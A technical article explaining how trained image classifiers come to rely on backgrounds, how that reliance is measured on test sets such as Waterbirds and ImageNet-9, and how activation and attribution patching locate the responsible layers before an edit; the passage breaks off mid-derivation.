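# Repairing background reliance in trained vision models by editing chosen layers and components

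## What background reliance is and what counts as repairing it after training

Background reliance is an image classifier's use of the scene around an object as evidence for the object's label. An image classifier is a neural network that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. During training it normally gets only pictures and labels, with nothing to mark which part of each picture the label refers to. If most of the ducks in its training photographs float on water, the network will usually learn to treat water as evidence for "duck". Such a link is a spurious correlation, meaning that it holds in the training data but is not inherent to the task. It can cause errors when the object and the scene point to different labels.

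The standard example of background reliance involves pictures of waterbirds on land. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built the Waterbirds dataset by pasting photographs of birds onto scenes of water or land, so that about 95% of the birds matched their surroundings. They trained a ResNet-50, a widely used image network, which labelled every training picture correctly and reached 97.3% average accuracy on new ones. But when the pictures were divided into four groups by kind of bird and kind of scene, its accuracy on the worst group was only 60.0%. The average was still high because mismatched pictures are rare. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.

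The reverse error also occurs. *Training on Plausible Counterfactuals Removes Spurious Correlations* (2025) includes examples of a landbird over water misclassified as a waterbird and a small dog outdoors misclassified as a big dog.

Waterbirds is a set of collages designed to induce background reliance, so it can't show how common that reliance is. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) started from ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They cut the objects out and filled the holes with plausible scenery. Six representative models still predicted the missing object's class 13.3% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for random guessing. The researchers also pasted objects into scenes typical of less and less related classes. Accuracy fell by roughly 9 to 19 percentage points between the closest and the most distant scenes, and it declined in all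 35 models they tested.

### Why standard training produces it

Standard training, known as empirical risk minimisation (ERM), adjusts a network's weights step by step to lower its average error on the training pictures, and does nothing to counter spurious correlations. On Waterbirds, a rule based only on the background would get 95% of the training pictures right, but one based only on the bird would get them all right, so it isn't obvious why training should favour the background at all.

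Part of the answer is speed. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and paused every few passes through the data to feed it landbirds on land in three versions: the full picture, the bird alone and the background alone. The scores from the background settled much sooner than the scores from the bird. They also proved a condition for this in a simplified model of training. Let $\beta_s$ and $\beta_c$ be the strengths of the background signal and the object signal, and let $\alpha$ be the share of training pictures in which the two agree. If

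$$\beta_s(2\alpha - 1) > \beta_c,$$

then early in training the network leans, on average, towards the right label where object and background agree and towards the wrong one where they don't. With $\alpha = 0.95$ the factor in brackets is 0.9, so the background signal needs to be only about 11% stronger than the bird.

By the end of training, the network correctly labels even the waterbirds on land in its training set, but it can still rely on the background more than the bird. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) shows why with a small example. Each input is a list of 300 numbers. The second number equals the label, +1 or −1, so it is enough to classify the input correctly. The first is a shortcut that is ten times as large, but its sign matches the label in only 90% of cases. The other 298 are random noise.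 A linear classifier trained on 1,000 such inputs classified all of them correctly. On new data in which the shortcut usually had the wrong sign, its accuracy was below 40%, which is worse than chance.

Training favours the shortcut because it needs a smaller weight. When some linear rule can separate the classes perfectly, gradient-based training moves towards the rule with the smallest weights that still clears every example by a fixed margin, say 1. Reaching that margin takes a weight of 1 on the reliable number but only 0.1 on the shortcut. The shortcut gets about 100 of the training inputs wrong, but the classifier can correct these by putting weight on the noise that distinguishes them. With $d$ noise coordinates, the benefit to these exceptions grows like $d$ and the disturbance to everything else only like $\sqrt{d}$, so the disturbance is relatively small when $d$ is large. New exceptions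 have different noise, so the weights learned from the training noise don't correct them.

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, found the same mixture of shortcut and memorised exceptions in image models. When they gave the rare groups extra weight in training, a small model misclassified 26.6% of its worst Waterbirds group, while models large enough to fit every training picture misclassified at least 42.4%. Size makes memorising easier, but it can't be the whole cause, because small models also did badly without the extra weight, and the linear classifier of Puli and colleagues had fewer weights than training examples.

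The same problem can occur with features other than backgrounds. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022), networks trained to name the scene instead of the bird relied on the bird, although they had also learned the scene. Backgrounds are a common case because they tend to have simple features and often fill most of the image, as Roder and Schweighofer (2026) point out in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*.

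### The parts that a repair can change

A network is a chain of layers. Each layer uses its weights to transform the numbers that the previous layer produced, called activations, and passes the result on. A feature is a property of the image that the activations encode, such as feathers or ripples. Sometimes a single neuron, one unit of a layer, tracks one feature. But networks seem to encode more features than they have neurons, so researchers usually look for a feature as a direction, a weighted combination of many neurons, as Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) explain in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*.

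In a convolutional network such as ResNet-50, most layers consist of filters: small grids of weights that slide across the image and respond to the same pattern wherever it occurs. At the end, the network condenses everything into one feature vector $h$, and the final layer turns it into one score per class,

$$s_c = w_c \cdot h + b_c,$$

where $w_c$ and $b_c$ are the weights and the constant for class $c$. The highest score wins. Suppose some direction in $h$ encodes water. If the weights for "waterbird" point partly along that direction, water raises the waterbird score whatever bird is in the picture.

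A vision transformer works differently. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, set out its structure. The model cuts the picture into patches, turns each patch into a vector and adds one more vector, the class token, which will carry the answer. Every layer then does two things. Its attention heads, which run in parallel, move information between positions, each as a weighted sum over the patches. Its MLP block, a small network, then processes each position separately. Both steps add their output to what is already there:

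$$\hat{Z} = Z + \mathrm{Attention}(Z), \qquad Z' = \hat{Z} + \mathrm{MLP}(\hat{Z}).$$

The running total $Z$ is the residual stream. Its structure matters for repair in two ways. First, information about a patch of water can reach the class token only through attention heads. Second, the final vector is, apart from a normalisation step, a sum of contributions from individual attention heads and MLP blocks, so a researcher can remove one contribution and see what changes.

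CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, has no fixed list of labels. Its image encoder, often a vision transformer, and its text encoder are trained to produce similar vectors for an image and its caption. To classify a picture, a user writes one short text per class, such as "An image of a waterbird", and CLIP picks the text whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the image vector. The text vectors therefore serve as the final classification layer, as *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) notes.

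Training on web captions has not eliminated background reliance. In *Concept Regions Matter* (2025), railway tracks led CLIP to answer "locomotive" or "bullet train" even when the object was something else. Roder and Schweighofer measured 31.5% accuracy for CLIP on its worst Waterbirds group. Qwen3-VL, a much newer model that answers questions about images, reached 70.6% when explicitly told to ignore the background.

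### Post-hoc repair and its range

A post-hoc repair changes a finished model, or its activations when it runs, without retraining the whole model. The change can be as small as a single weight, as in *Single-weight Model Editing for Post-hoc Spurious Correlation Neutralization* (Hakemi, Akhtar and colleagues, 2025). Other methods rewrite one layer so that it responds differently to one input pattern. Some leave the weights alone and suppress activations. For example, an experiment in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) switches off single features that represent a misleading cue, such as graffiti for the class "freight car". SpuFix, a technique from *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022), also needs no retraining or new labels.

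In the largest repairs, the owner freezes most of the network and retrains a few parts. *Deep Attention Reweighting* (2026) trains a new attention-based step for combining features on top of a frozen network, and compares this method with a version that retrains the final layer and the last convolutional layer. Hakemi and colleagues use "post-hoc" only for edits without retraining, while *Deep Attention Reweighting* also applies it to retrained parts. The broader usage is more practical, since an owner with a faulty model will want to compare all of these options.

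The alternative is to retrain the model from scratch, which takes data, labels and computation. For large models, the computation alone rules this out for most owners. CLIP's developers collected 400 million image–text pairs and trained their largest vision transformer for 12 days on 256 GPUs. DINOv3, a general-purpose vision model, needed no human labels, but its training set included 1.689 billion images selected from about 17 billion public Instagram pictures. *DINOv3* (2025) puts a single training run at 61,440 GPU-hours. Someone who downloads the weights of such a model doesn't have the training images or the hardware to retrain it.

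Smaller jobs can take little training time. In *Standing on Open Shoulders* (2026), adapting an open wildlife model to British camera-trap pictures took about 44 minutes of training, not counting the original training, which the model's developers had paid for. For such jobs, the obstacle is more likely to be getting the right pictures. Teaching a network to recognise cows without relying on grass requires pictures of cows elsewhere, and Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2021), in *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules*, ask how one would get pictures of cows on a beach. Even a small number of rare pictures can greatly affect accuracy. When Roder and Schweighofer removed the 240 mismatched images from the Waterbirds training set, worst-group accuracy under standard training fell from 74.9% to 33.4%. Hakemi and colleagues also observe that the fault is usually discovered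 after deployment, by a user who never had the training data.

Post-hoc repair reduces these requirements but doesn't eliminate them. Most methods need at least a few images that show the fault. All of them need access to the model's weights or activations, so a customer who can only send images to a remote service can't use any of them.

### Three aims that are easy to confuse

If $f(o, b)$ is the model's answer for object $o$ on background $b$, then a model that ignores backgrounds satisfies $f(o, b) = f(o, b')$ for every pair of backgrounds $b$ and $b'$. This is a demanding aim, and it is what people usually mean by removing a spurious correlation.

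Making the model treat an unfamiliar background as a familiar one only requires $f(o, b_{\text{new}}) = f(o, b_{\text{old}})$ for one chosen pair of backgrounds. Santurkar and colleagues edited a classifier so that it would process snowy roads as ordinary roads. It then recognised vehicles in snow better, but the edit does nothing to stop the model from using roads as evidence for vehicles and, if anything, leads it to use snowy roads as evidence too.

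Correcting particular wrong answers requires only that $f(x_i) = y_i$ for a list of pictures $x_i$ with known labels $y_i$. This can be done without reducing background reliance. For example, if the constant $b_c$ for "waterbird" in the final layer is raised, many waterbirds on land will be classified correctly, but more landbirds on water will be misclassified, because the background still affects the class scores exactly as much as before.

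Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* that correcting a learned fault is easier than adapting a model to new conditions. The model already processes the clean version of the picture properly, so the edit only has to make it process the corrupted version the same way. With a new kind of scene, the owner may need many more examples to identify what the edit should act on. Their argument assumes that the model was trained on both clean and corrupted pictures, which an owner can't always check.

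Even the first aim isn't always worth pursuing in full, because background is often good evidence. When Bersch and colleagues put ImageNet objects on plain backgrounds, accuracy dropped by about 12 to 16 points. Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2025), in *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition*, describe a particular dog that is almost impossible to identify without its owners in the picture. They also cite an experiment in which a classifier trained only on backgrounds correctly classified nearly 75% of the images that an object-only classifier had missed. But background can also mislead, as in their example of a cheetah after a snowfall in South Africa, where the scene suggests a snow leopard. In their own tests, classifiers that saw only the object did better on unusual backgrounds and worse on ordinary ones.

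The right amount of background reliance depends on where the model will be used. Hakemi and colleagues give the example of seagulls, for which the sea is a fair clue in typical nature photographs. They therefore designed their edit to let the model's owner set how strongly it suppresses a feature.

### The steps of a repair

The natural order of work is to measure the model's reliance on background, locate it in the network, edit the network and test the result. Pahde and colleagues follow a similar sequence for medical images. They reveal a bias, model how the network represents it, revise the network and evaluate it again, repeating the steps if needed.

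Background reliance is measured before the edit because a model can have high average accuracy and still fail on one group of images, and because nobody can judge the edit's effect without a baseline. Images sorted into groups are useful for this, as are exemplar pairs, which are two versions of one image that differ only in the feature to be repaired, such as the background.

Locating, or localisation, means estimating which components cause the error. Yang and colleagues got very different results when they tried their edit on different layers of a ResNet-18, and no single layer was best in every case, so editing a late layer by default may not give the best repair.

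The edit may then take seconds, and some methods need only a single exemplar pair. Testing needs far more pictures, none of them used to choose the edit. Some should repeat the original fault on new backgrounds. Others should be unrelated to the fault, because an edit can also unintentionally change other predictions, and those changes won't show up on the pictures that prompted the repair.

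## Measuring the fault before editing

Measuring how much a model relies on background requires pictures in which object and background vary independently, and ordinary test sets contain few of them. Sagawa and colleagues designed the Waterbirds test set to include such pictures. They cut birds out of photographs in the CUB collection, which includes an outline of every bird, and pasted them onto scenes of oceans, lakes, and bamboo or broadleaf forests from the Places collection. They labelled seabirds and waterfowl "waterbird" and all other species "landbird". In the training set, 95% of birds appear on the matching background. In the validation set, which researchers use to choose settings, and in the test set, half of each kind of bird is on water and half on land.

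### From four accuracies to a measure of reliance

A model tested on Waterbirds gets four accuracies, one per group. Ranasinghe, McKinzie and colleagues (2022), in *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models*, measured them for their own version of CLIP and for CLIPpy, a variant they trained to better capture where things are in a picture. Neither model was trained on the Waterbirds training set.

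| Accuracy (%) | Waterbird on water | Waterbird on land | Landbird on land | Landbird on water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 80.2 | 48.1 | 71.7 | 38.8 |
| CLIPpy | 76.9 | 74.9 | 84.1 | 80.0 |

Worst-group accuracy is the lowest number in each row, which is 38.8% for CLIP. The models chose among three answers, so guessing would give about 33%.

The gap to average accuracy is the average minus the worst group's accuracy, and it depends heavily on how the average is calculated. The plain mean of CLIP's four group accuracies is 59.7%, which gives a gap of 20.9 points. Counting every test picture once gives an average of 57.2% and a gap of 18.4 points. Sagawa and colleagues weight each group by its share of the training set, where landbirds on land make up about 73% of the pictures. For the same model, this gives an average of 72.0% and a gap of 33.2 points. Gaps from two papers are therefore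 comparable only if both use the same weights.

The background drop compares accuracy on one kind of object across two backgrounds:

$$D_y = A_{y,\,\text{usual}} - A_{y,\,\text{unusual}}.$$

For CLIP, the gap is 80.2 − 48.1 = 32.1 points for waterbirds and 71.7 − 38.8 = 32.9 points for landbirds. For CLIPpy, it is only 2.0 and 4.1 points, although CLIPpy still misclassifies a quarter of the images in its worst group. Most of those errors must have a cause other than the background, such as birds that are hard to recognise anywhere, so a background repair wouldn't correct them.

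Worst-group accuracy can also improve while reliance on the background stays the same. Shifting the constants in CLIP's final scores slightly towards "landbird" could bring accuracy on both mismatched groups to around 43%, raising worst-group accuracy by 4 or 5 points without changing how the background affects the scores.

Even the background drop can miss some of the reliance, because errors in opposite directions cancel. If a new background changes 12% of answers from right to wrong and 8% from wrong to right, accuracy falls by only 4 points, although 20% of the answers depended on the background. Exemplar pairs let researchers count these changes individually. Waterbirds doesn't include such pairs, because each test bird appears on only one background, but anyone with the birds' outlines can make them.

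A directed version of this count is useful when one background is associated with one class. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) took pictures the model did not assign to class $j$, added the misleading feature, and computed the share the model then assigned to $j$. They classed a model as faulty if this share was above 0.85, and as normal if it was below 0.1 for every feature and class they checked.

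### How much of a difference is noise

The Waterbirds test set has 5,794 pictures and the validation set 1,199, according to Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations*. Most show landbirds, and each of the two waterbird groups has 642 test pictures and 133 validation pictures. That leaves 4,510 landbirds in the test set, or 2,255 per background.

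For a group of $n$ pictures and an accuracy of $p$, the standard error is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

and a 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors each way. At $p = 0.9$ and $n = 642$ the standard error is 1.18 points, so a measured accuracy of 90% is compatible with anything from about 87.7% to 92.3%. With 133 validation pictures the interval runs from 84.9% to 95.1%.

When two repairs are compared, the errors of both measurements affect the result. If each repair were tested on its own 642 pictures, the difference between them would be uncertain by about 3.3 points either way. Researchers usually test both repairs on the same pictures, which reduces the uncertainty because only pictures that one model gets right and the other gets wrong affect the difference. If these make up a share $d$ of the $n$ pictures in the group, the standard error of the difference is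 roughly $\sqrt{d/n}$. The uncertainty is then 1.7 points when the models differ on 5% of the pictures and 2.4 points when they differ on 10%. Two points correspond to only 13 birds. If a paper reports 91% for its own method and 90% for a rival, that is therefore very weak evidence about which is better.

Taking the minimum biases the result slightly downward. If both waterbird groups have a true accuracy of 90%, the lower of the two measured accuracies will on average be about 0.7 points too low on the test set and 1.5 points too low on the validation set.

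The intervals above don't include variation from training. Darbinyan and colleagues trained a linear classifier on fixed ResNet-50 features five times, each time on a resampled training set. Its worst-group accuracy averaged 60.2%, with a standard deviation of 1.8 points. A repair that learns from a small set of pictures may vary in the same way, so anyone evaluating one should repeat it with different pictures and report the spread.

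Real validation data would usually be worse than this. Sagawa and colleagues point out that they could balance the backgrounds only because they made the pictures themselves. If the validation set had the same 95% correlation as the training set, about 13 of its 266 waterbirds would be on land. Each misclassified bird would then lower that group's accuracy by almost 8 points, so choosing the strength of an edit from such a set would mostly be fitting noise.

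### Larger test sets and natural photographs

Waterbirds has two classes and four types of scene. A few of its backgrounds contain extra birds, which Darbinyan and colleagues noticed while outlining the birds with a segmentation model. ImageNet-9 is broader. In *Noise or Signal* (2020), Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues grouped ImageNet pictures into nine classes, such as dog, insect and vehicle, with 450 test pictures per class, and made seven altered versions of them. Some versions contain only the background or only the object. Three others place the object on a background from another picture. Mixed-Same uses a background from the same class, Mixed-Rand from a random class, and Mixed-Next from the next class in the list.

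Their main measure, the BG-gap, is accuracy on Mixed-Same minus accuracy on Mixed-Rand. Comparing Mixed-Rand with the original pictures instead would overstate the effect of the background's class. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet scored 96.2% on the originals, 82.3% on Mixed-Same and 76.3% on Mixed-Rand. Of the total fall of 19.9 points, 13.9 occur even when the new background belongs to the right class. Rough edges, traces of the old scene and the loss of details specific to that scene could all contribute. Only the remaining 6.0 points measure the effect of the background's class.

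The ImageNet-trained models had gaps of 6 to 14 points, while models trained only on pictures from the nine classes had gaps of 13 to 22 points. Neither the number of pictures nor the coarser labels explained much of this difference. More accurate models tended to have smaller gaps.

Xiao and colleagues also searched for the most harmful background for each object. For 87.5% of objects, at least one background made the model answer with the background's class. This figure measures the worst case, in which someone picks the background to fool the model, so it is a poor guide to how often the model would fail in ordinary use.

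Natural photographs avoid the problems of pasting. MetaShift sorts them by what appears alongside the main object, and in a common version of its cat-and-dog task the training cats are mostly indoors and the training dogs mostly outdoors. CounterAnimal, a test set built for CLIP, contrasts photographs of the same animal in common and uncommon surroundings, such as polar bears on snow and on grass. But natural photographs can also differ in uncontrolled ways besides the background. Dogs photographed indoors may be smaller breeds, lie down more often or be closer to the camera, and a drop in accuracy could come from any of these. CounterAnimal also uses backgrounds chosen because CLIP did badly on them, so it exposes CLIP's weaknesses well but biases comparisons with other kinds of model against CLIP.

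Spurious ImageNet tests for the opposite error, in which the scene alone triggers the label. For each of 100 features, *Spurious Features Everywhere* provides 75 real photographs that contain the feature but not the object, such as a bird feeder without a hummingbird. The score is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the model gives a higher class score to a random picture of the object than to a random picture of the feature alone. A perfect score is 1, and chance is 0.5. ConvNeXt-L, a large convolutional network, scored 0.803 when trained on ImageNet alone and 0.910 when pretrained on the larger ImageNet-21k.

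These photographs need no masks and contain no editing artefacts. However, a picture entered the set only if two people agreed that the object was absent and at least two of four chosen classifiers misclassified the picture, so the set favours errors that those classifiers make. Many of the features are objects, such as flags or graffiti, rather than backgrounds in the usual sense. Since every picture lacks the object, a good score doesn't show that the model would recognise a hummingbird in an unusual place.

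Hard ImageNet covers 15 ImageNet classes whose objects are often small and whose backgrounds are strong clues to the label. It includes outlines of the objects, so testers can remove an object and check whether the model still predicts its label. *Spurious Features Everywhere* notes that in some of these classes, such as "puck" and "balance beam", the standard cropping of test pictures often removes the object. A model can then classify those pictures correctly only by using the background, so a successful repair should reduce accuracy on them.

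Another approach is to damage part of a picture and measure how much accuracy falls. For *Salient ImageNet* (2021), Singla and Feizi had crowdworkers judge whether individual neurons of a network responded to the object or to something else. They used the neurons' activation maps to mark object regions and spurious regions in 52,521 pictures, then added noise to one kind of region at a time. Four standard models lost about as much accuracy from noise in the spurious regions as from noise on the object. For the class "drake", a ResNet-50 lost more than 40 points of accuracy from noise on a spurious region and less than 5 from noise on the duck.

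*A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity to Foregrounds* (Moayeri, 2022) also added noise, and found that models were on average more sensitive to noise in the foreground than in the background, with some striking exceptions. The disagreement with Singla and Feizi may come partly from where the noise was added. Their masks cover the features that matter most for each class, not everything outside the object, so noise there should do more damage than noise spread over the whole background.

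### Making exemplar pairs

Most methods for making an image pair start by separating the object from its background. This is easy for Waterbirds because CUB, the source of its bird images, includes outlines. For ImageNet-9, Xiao and colleagues used GrabCut, an algorithm that estimates an object's outline from a box around it, and removed the worst results from the test set by hand. A model's owner who has no outlines can use a segmentation model, as Darbinyan and colleagues did.

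Pasting the object onto a typical background and an unusual one then gives a pair of images. Pasting both times is safer than using the original photograph as one of the pair, because otherwise the images also differ in whether the object was pasted, and an edit may teach the model to ignore pasted edges instead of water. Xiao and colleagues compare Mixed-Same with Mixed-Rand for the same reason. Object size, position and lighting should also match.

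To show only the background, an image needs something in place of the object. A black patch in the object's shape leaves its outline visible, and a rectangular patch still shows its size. Xiao and colleagues estimated how much these cues help a model by training one on objects without backgrounds and testing it on backgrounds without objects. It classified about 23% of the test images correctly, compared with the 11% expected from guessing.

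Inpainting, in which a generative model fills the hole with plausible scenery, looks more natural. Xiao and colleagues avoided it because such a model might have learned the correlation under study and could fill a gap in a flower with an insect. Bersch and colleagues used it to make 1,137 empty backgrounds, with people supervising the results. They also checked whether pasting could explain their main result, that accuracy declines as backgrounds become less related to the object. The decline remained after they controlled for the object's size and position and for the particular object and scene. It also remained in a separate sample of 30,000 composites after they controlled for visible discontinuities at the object's edge.

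Generating a whole new background carries the same risk. ImageNet-B is a test set that keeps the object in each picture but changes the background, sometimes to one generated from a text prompt containing only the class name. *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (Fathi, Ayar and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, on 20 ImageNet-B classes. Accuracy was 97.5% on the original pictures and 99.6% on those with backgrounds generated from the class name. The new backgrounds evidently added evidence for the right answer, perhaps even parts of the object, so a pair made this way wouldn't isolate the model's response to an unfamiliar scene.

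Style transfer changes the texture of a region while keeping its layout. Santurkar and colleagues used it for some of their edits, such as giving the road under a vehicle the texture of snow. The object stays in place, so it has no cut-out edge, but the road lacks the drifts, tracks and different light of real snow. If the segmentation is imprecise, the texture also spreads onto the object, so the object differs between the two pictures as well.

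Vision transformers offer a way to remove background without replacing it, because they can process a picture with some of its patches missing. Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, removed the 196 patches of an image one at a time and recorded how much the model's confidence in the right class fell:

$$\Delta_k = \hat{y} - \hat{y}_{-k}.$$

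They then divided the largest fall outside the object's box by the largest fall inside it. A ratio above 1 means the most influential patch is outside the box. On correctly classified ImageNet images, the mean ratio was 0.64 for a transformer trained on labels and 0.35 for one with the same architecture that was first trained without labels by a method called DINO.

Removing one patch at a time avoids the artefacts of filling, but it probably underestimates reliance on large uniform backgrounds. If water covers 100 patches, removing one leaves 99 that still show water. The bounding boxes are also unreliable. They cover more than 160 of the 196 patches in 11,221 ImageNet validation pictures, and in the class "rapeseed" some boxes mark a few plants while others mark the whole field.

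### Why saliency maps are weak evidence

A saliency map colours each pixel by its estimated influence on the model's answer, usually calculated from how much the class score would respond to small changes in that pixel. If the highlighted area shifts from the water to the bird after an edit, that alone does not prove the edit repaired the model.

Adebayo and colleagues tested whether saliency maps reveal a fault. They trained networks on X-rays and dog photographs after adding an artificial clue to every training picture of one class. The clue was a small text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They then compared saliency maps from these networks with maps from normal ones. When the tester knew the clue and it was easy to see, the maps could confirm that the network used it. The maps did much worse when the clue was a blurred background. On pictures without the clue, maps from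 faulty and normal networks were too similar for a tester to reliably suspect a fault. Some maps also highlighted the clue in networks that didn't rely on it.

In a separate study, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, decided whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. None of the explanation methods helped participants who hadn't heard about possible spurious clues. Only one method helped participants who had heard about them, and only when the clues were visible. This method measures how strongly a class depends on a concept the user specifies in advance, and it doesn't produce a saliency map.

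These experiments did not include repaired models, but the false alarms matter for repair. If a map can highlight a feature that the model doesn't use, a change in the highlighted area may not mean a change in what the model uses. Background reliance is also closer to the blur than to the text tag, since it can involve colour or texture spread across the whole scene. Xiao and colleagues show how to use maps properly. A network they trained on Mixed-Rand pictures produced maps with more emphasis on the object, but the convincing evidence was that its accuracy varied by at most 3.8 points across five test sets with the same objects and different backgrounds.

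### Background reliance in 2026

The decline that Bersch and colleagues measured in November 2026, as scenes became less related to the object, also occurred in CLIP. They measured the distance between two classes by comparing the classes' weight vectors in the final layers of ten ImageNet classifiers and averaging the results, with lower cosine similarity meaning greater distance. Distances based on word meanings, such as those in the dictionary-like database WordNet, gave curves with qualitatively different shapes.

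The decline came mainly from natural scenes. For a minority of backgrounds, more often man-made ones, accuracy rose with distance. A test that uses only forests and water, like Waterbirds, may therefore overstate the harm an average background does.

With the object removed from the scenes, the models' wrong answers were still far from random. About a quarter of them were among the 25 classes closest to the missing object's class, nearly nine times as many as chance would give. The best models' top five predictions included the missing object's class for up to about 40% of the scenes.

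Some newer image classifiers rely on background more than CLIP does. A diffusion classifier reuses a model that generates images from text. It adds noise to the picture, uses the model to predict that noise once for each candidate label, and chooses the label with the smallest prediction error. Fathi and colleagues compared a diffusion classifier built on Stable Diffusion 2 with an OpenCLIP model that has the same text encoder. The diffusion classifier's accuracy fell from 91.4% to 76.8% when backgrounds had conflicting colours and to 72.4% when they had conflicting textures. OpenCLIP's accuracy fell less, from 97.5% to 92.0% and 90.1% respectively.

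The likely reason is that the scoring rule adds up the error over the whole picture, so a large background can outweigh a small object. Removing the background lowered the diffusion classifier's accuracy by about 10 points, to 81.3%, while OpenCLIP stayed at 97.1%. A smaller test with Stable Diffusion 3, which has a different architecture, showed the same pattern.

Both sets of measurements are recent, but many of the models measured are older. The six that Bersch and colleagues highlight all came out by 2021, and Stable Diffusion 2 came out in 2022. These models are still relevant to repair because their weights are public and people continue to build on them.

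## Finding the layer or component responsible

An exemplar pair can show that a new background changed a model's answer, but not which components carried the change. A network may encode the background in a layer without using it, a distinction that *Representation Is Not Reliance* draws for vision models that learn misleading cues. The common shortcut of training a probe, a small classifier that predicts the background from a layer's activations, and choosing the layer where it does best can therefore pick the wrong layer. The methods below instead change activations or weights, or estimate the effect of changing them, and check how the answer responds.

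### Activation patching

Activation patching copies activations from one run of a model into another. Suppose a model recognises a waterbird on water (the clean picture) but misclassifies the same bird in a forest (the corrupted picture). The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on the clean picture and store the output of every component.
2. Run it on the corrupted picture and record the margin $m$, which is the score of the right class minus the score of the wrong one.
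3. Run it on the corrupted picture again, but overwrite the output of one component $u$ with the stored clean version. The later layers compute as usual. Record the new margin.
4. Repeat step 3 for every other component.

The recovery of component $u$ is the share of the lost margin that returns:

$$R_u = \frac{m_u - m_{\text{corrupted}}}{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}.$$

If the margin is 4 on the clean picture, −2 on the corrupted one and 1 after the patch, the recovery is 0.5.

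*On the Limits of Representation-Based Test-Time Adaptation for Multimodal LLMs* (2026) used this measure on the image encoder of a multimodal language model, with damaged pictures instead of new backgrounds. Replacing the output of a whole block restored the clean margin exactly in every run, because everything after the block then received the same input as in the clean run. This is a good check that the code works, but it doesn't show which layer or component is responsible. A useful patch has to be narrower, such as one attention head, one filter, one region of the picture, or only what a layer adds to the residual stream.

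The same paper treats the recovery as an upper limit on what any correction confined to that component could achieve. This limit applies to corrections that try to restore the clean activation, but an edit that writes values that never occur in a clean run may raise the margin further.

Results also depend on depth. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) patched vision transformers that count simple shapes. In one test, the clean picture showed a rectangle and three squares, and the corrupted picture showed only the rectangle. Copying the clean activations at the rectangle's position into the corrupted run changed the answer from 1 to 2 in layers 6 to 8 but had no effect in layers 9 to 11, presumably because the model had by then moved the count elsewhere, probably to the class token. The pattern held across 20 pairs of pictures.

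### A faster estimate and its errors

Exact patching takes one run per component, which is expensive in large models. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from gradients. If $a$ is a component's activation in the corrupted run, $a + \delta$ its activation in the clean run and $M$ the margin, then

$$M(a+\delta) - M(a) \approx \nabla_a M \cdot \delta.$$

One backward pass gives the gradient for every component. The estimate assumes that the margin changes linearly as the activation moves from $a$ to $a + \delta$.

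*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) compared attribution patching estimates with exact patching in 14 combinations of language model and task. For the five most influential components, the average error was between 7% and 69% of the range of true effects. One attention head in GPT-2 ranked 7th by its true effect but 27th by its estimated effect, which was too small by a factor of 4.4.

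The main source of error is the next term of the Taylor expansion, $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^{\top} H \delta$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $M$. This term depends mostly on how the later layers respond to the patch, and it had almost no correlation with the curvature of the patched neuron itself. Zhang and Wang divide the size of this term by that of the first-order estimate to get a reliability score. In one model, a cut-off of 0.3 flagged 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were that far off. Adding the term to the estimate usually reduced the error, but in one case it raised the error from 22% to 47%. Splitting the patch into five smaller steps brought that error down to 18%.

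This correction wouldn't help much with a ResNet. Its activation function, ReLU, sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so each class score is made of linear pieces joined at kinks. The second derivatives are therefore zero almost everywhere, and the reliability score would be zero even for a patch that crosses many kinks. Averaging gradients at several points between $a$ and $a + \delta$ is a better choice. Exact patching is also often practical for an image classifier. A ResNet-50 has 22,720 convolution filters, so a full scan of one exemplar pair takes about that many runs of a fairly small model.

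### Scoring layers by how much an edit would help

Yang and colleagues use gradients to choose a layer for a rank-one edit. They start with integrated gradients, which add up a model's sensitivity along a path between two inputs. The path here blends the corrupted picture $\tilde{x}$ into the clean picture $x$:

$$\hat{x}(\alpha) = \tilde{x} + \alpha(x - \tilde{x}), \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

Let $h_i$ be the activations of layer $l$ and $f$ the model's output for the class in question. By the chain rule,

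$$f(x) - f(\tilde{x}) = \sum_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial h_i}\,\frac{dh_i}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha.$$

The left side doesn't depend on the layer, so the right side must add up to the same total for any layer that the whole signal passes through, whether that layer has a thousand activations or a million. Layers of different sizes can therefore be compared.

The formula that Yang and colleagues compute is slightly different:

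$$M_i^l = \big(h_i(x) - h_i(\tilde{x})\big)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial h_i}\,d\alpha.$$

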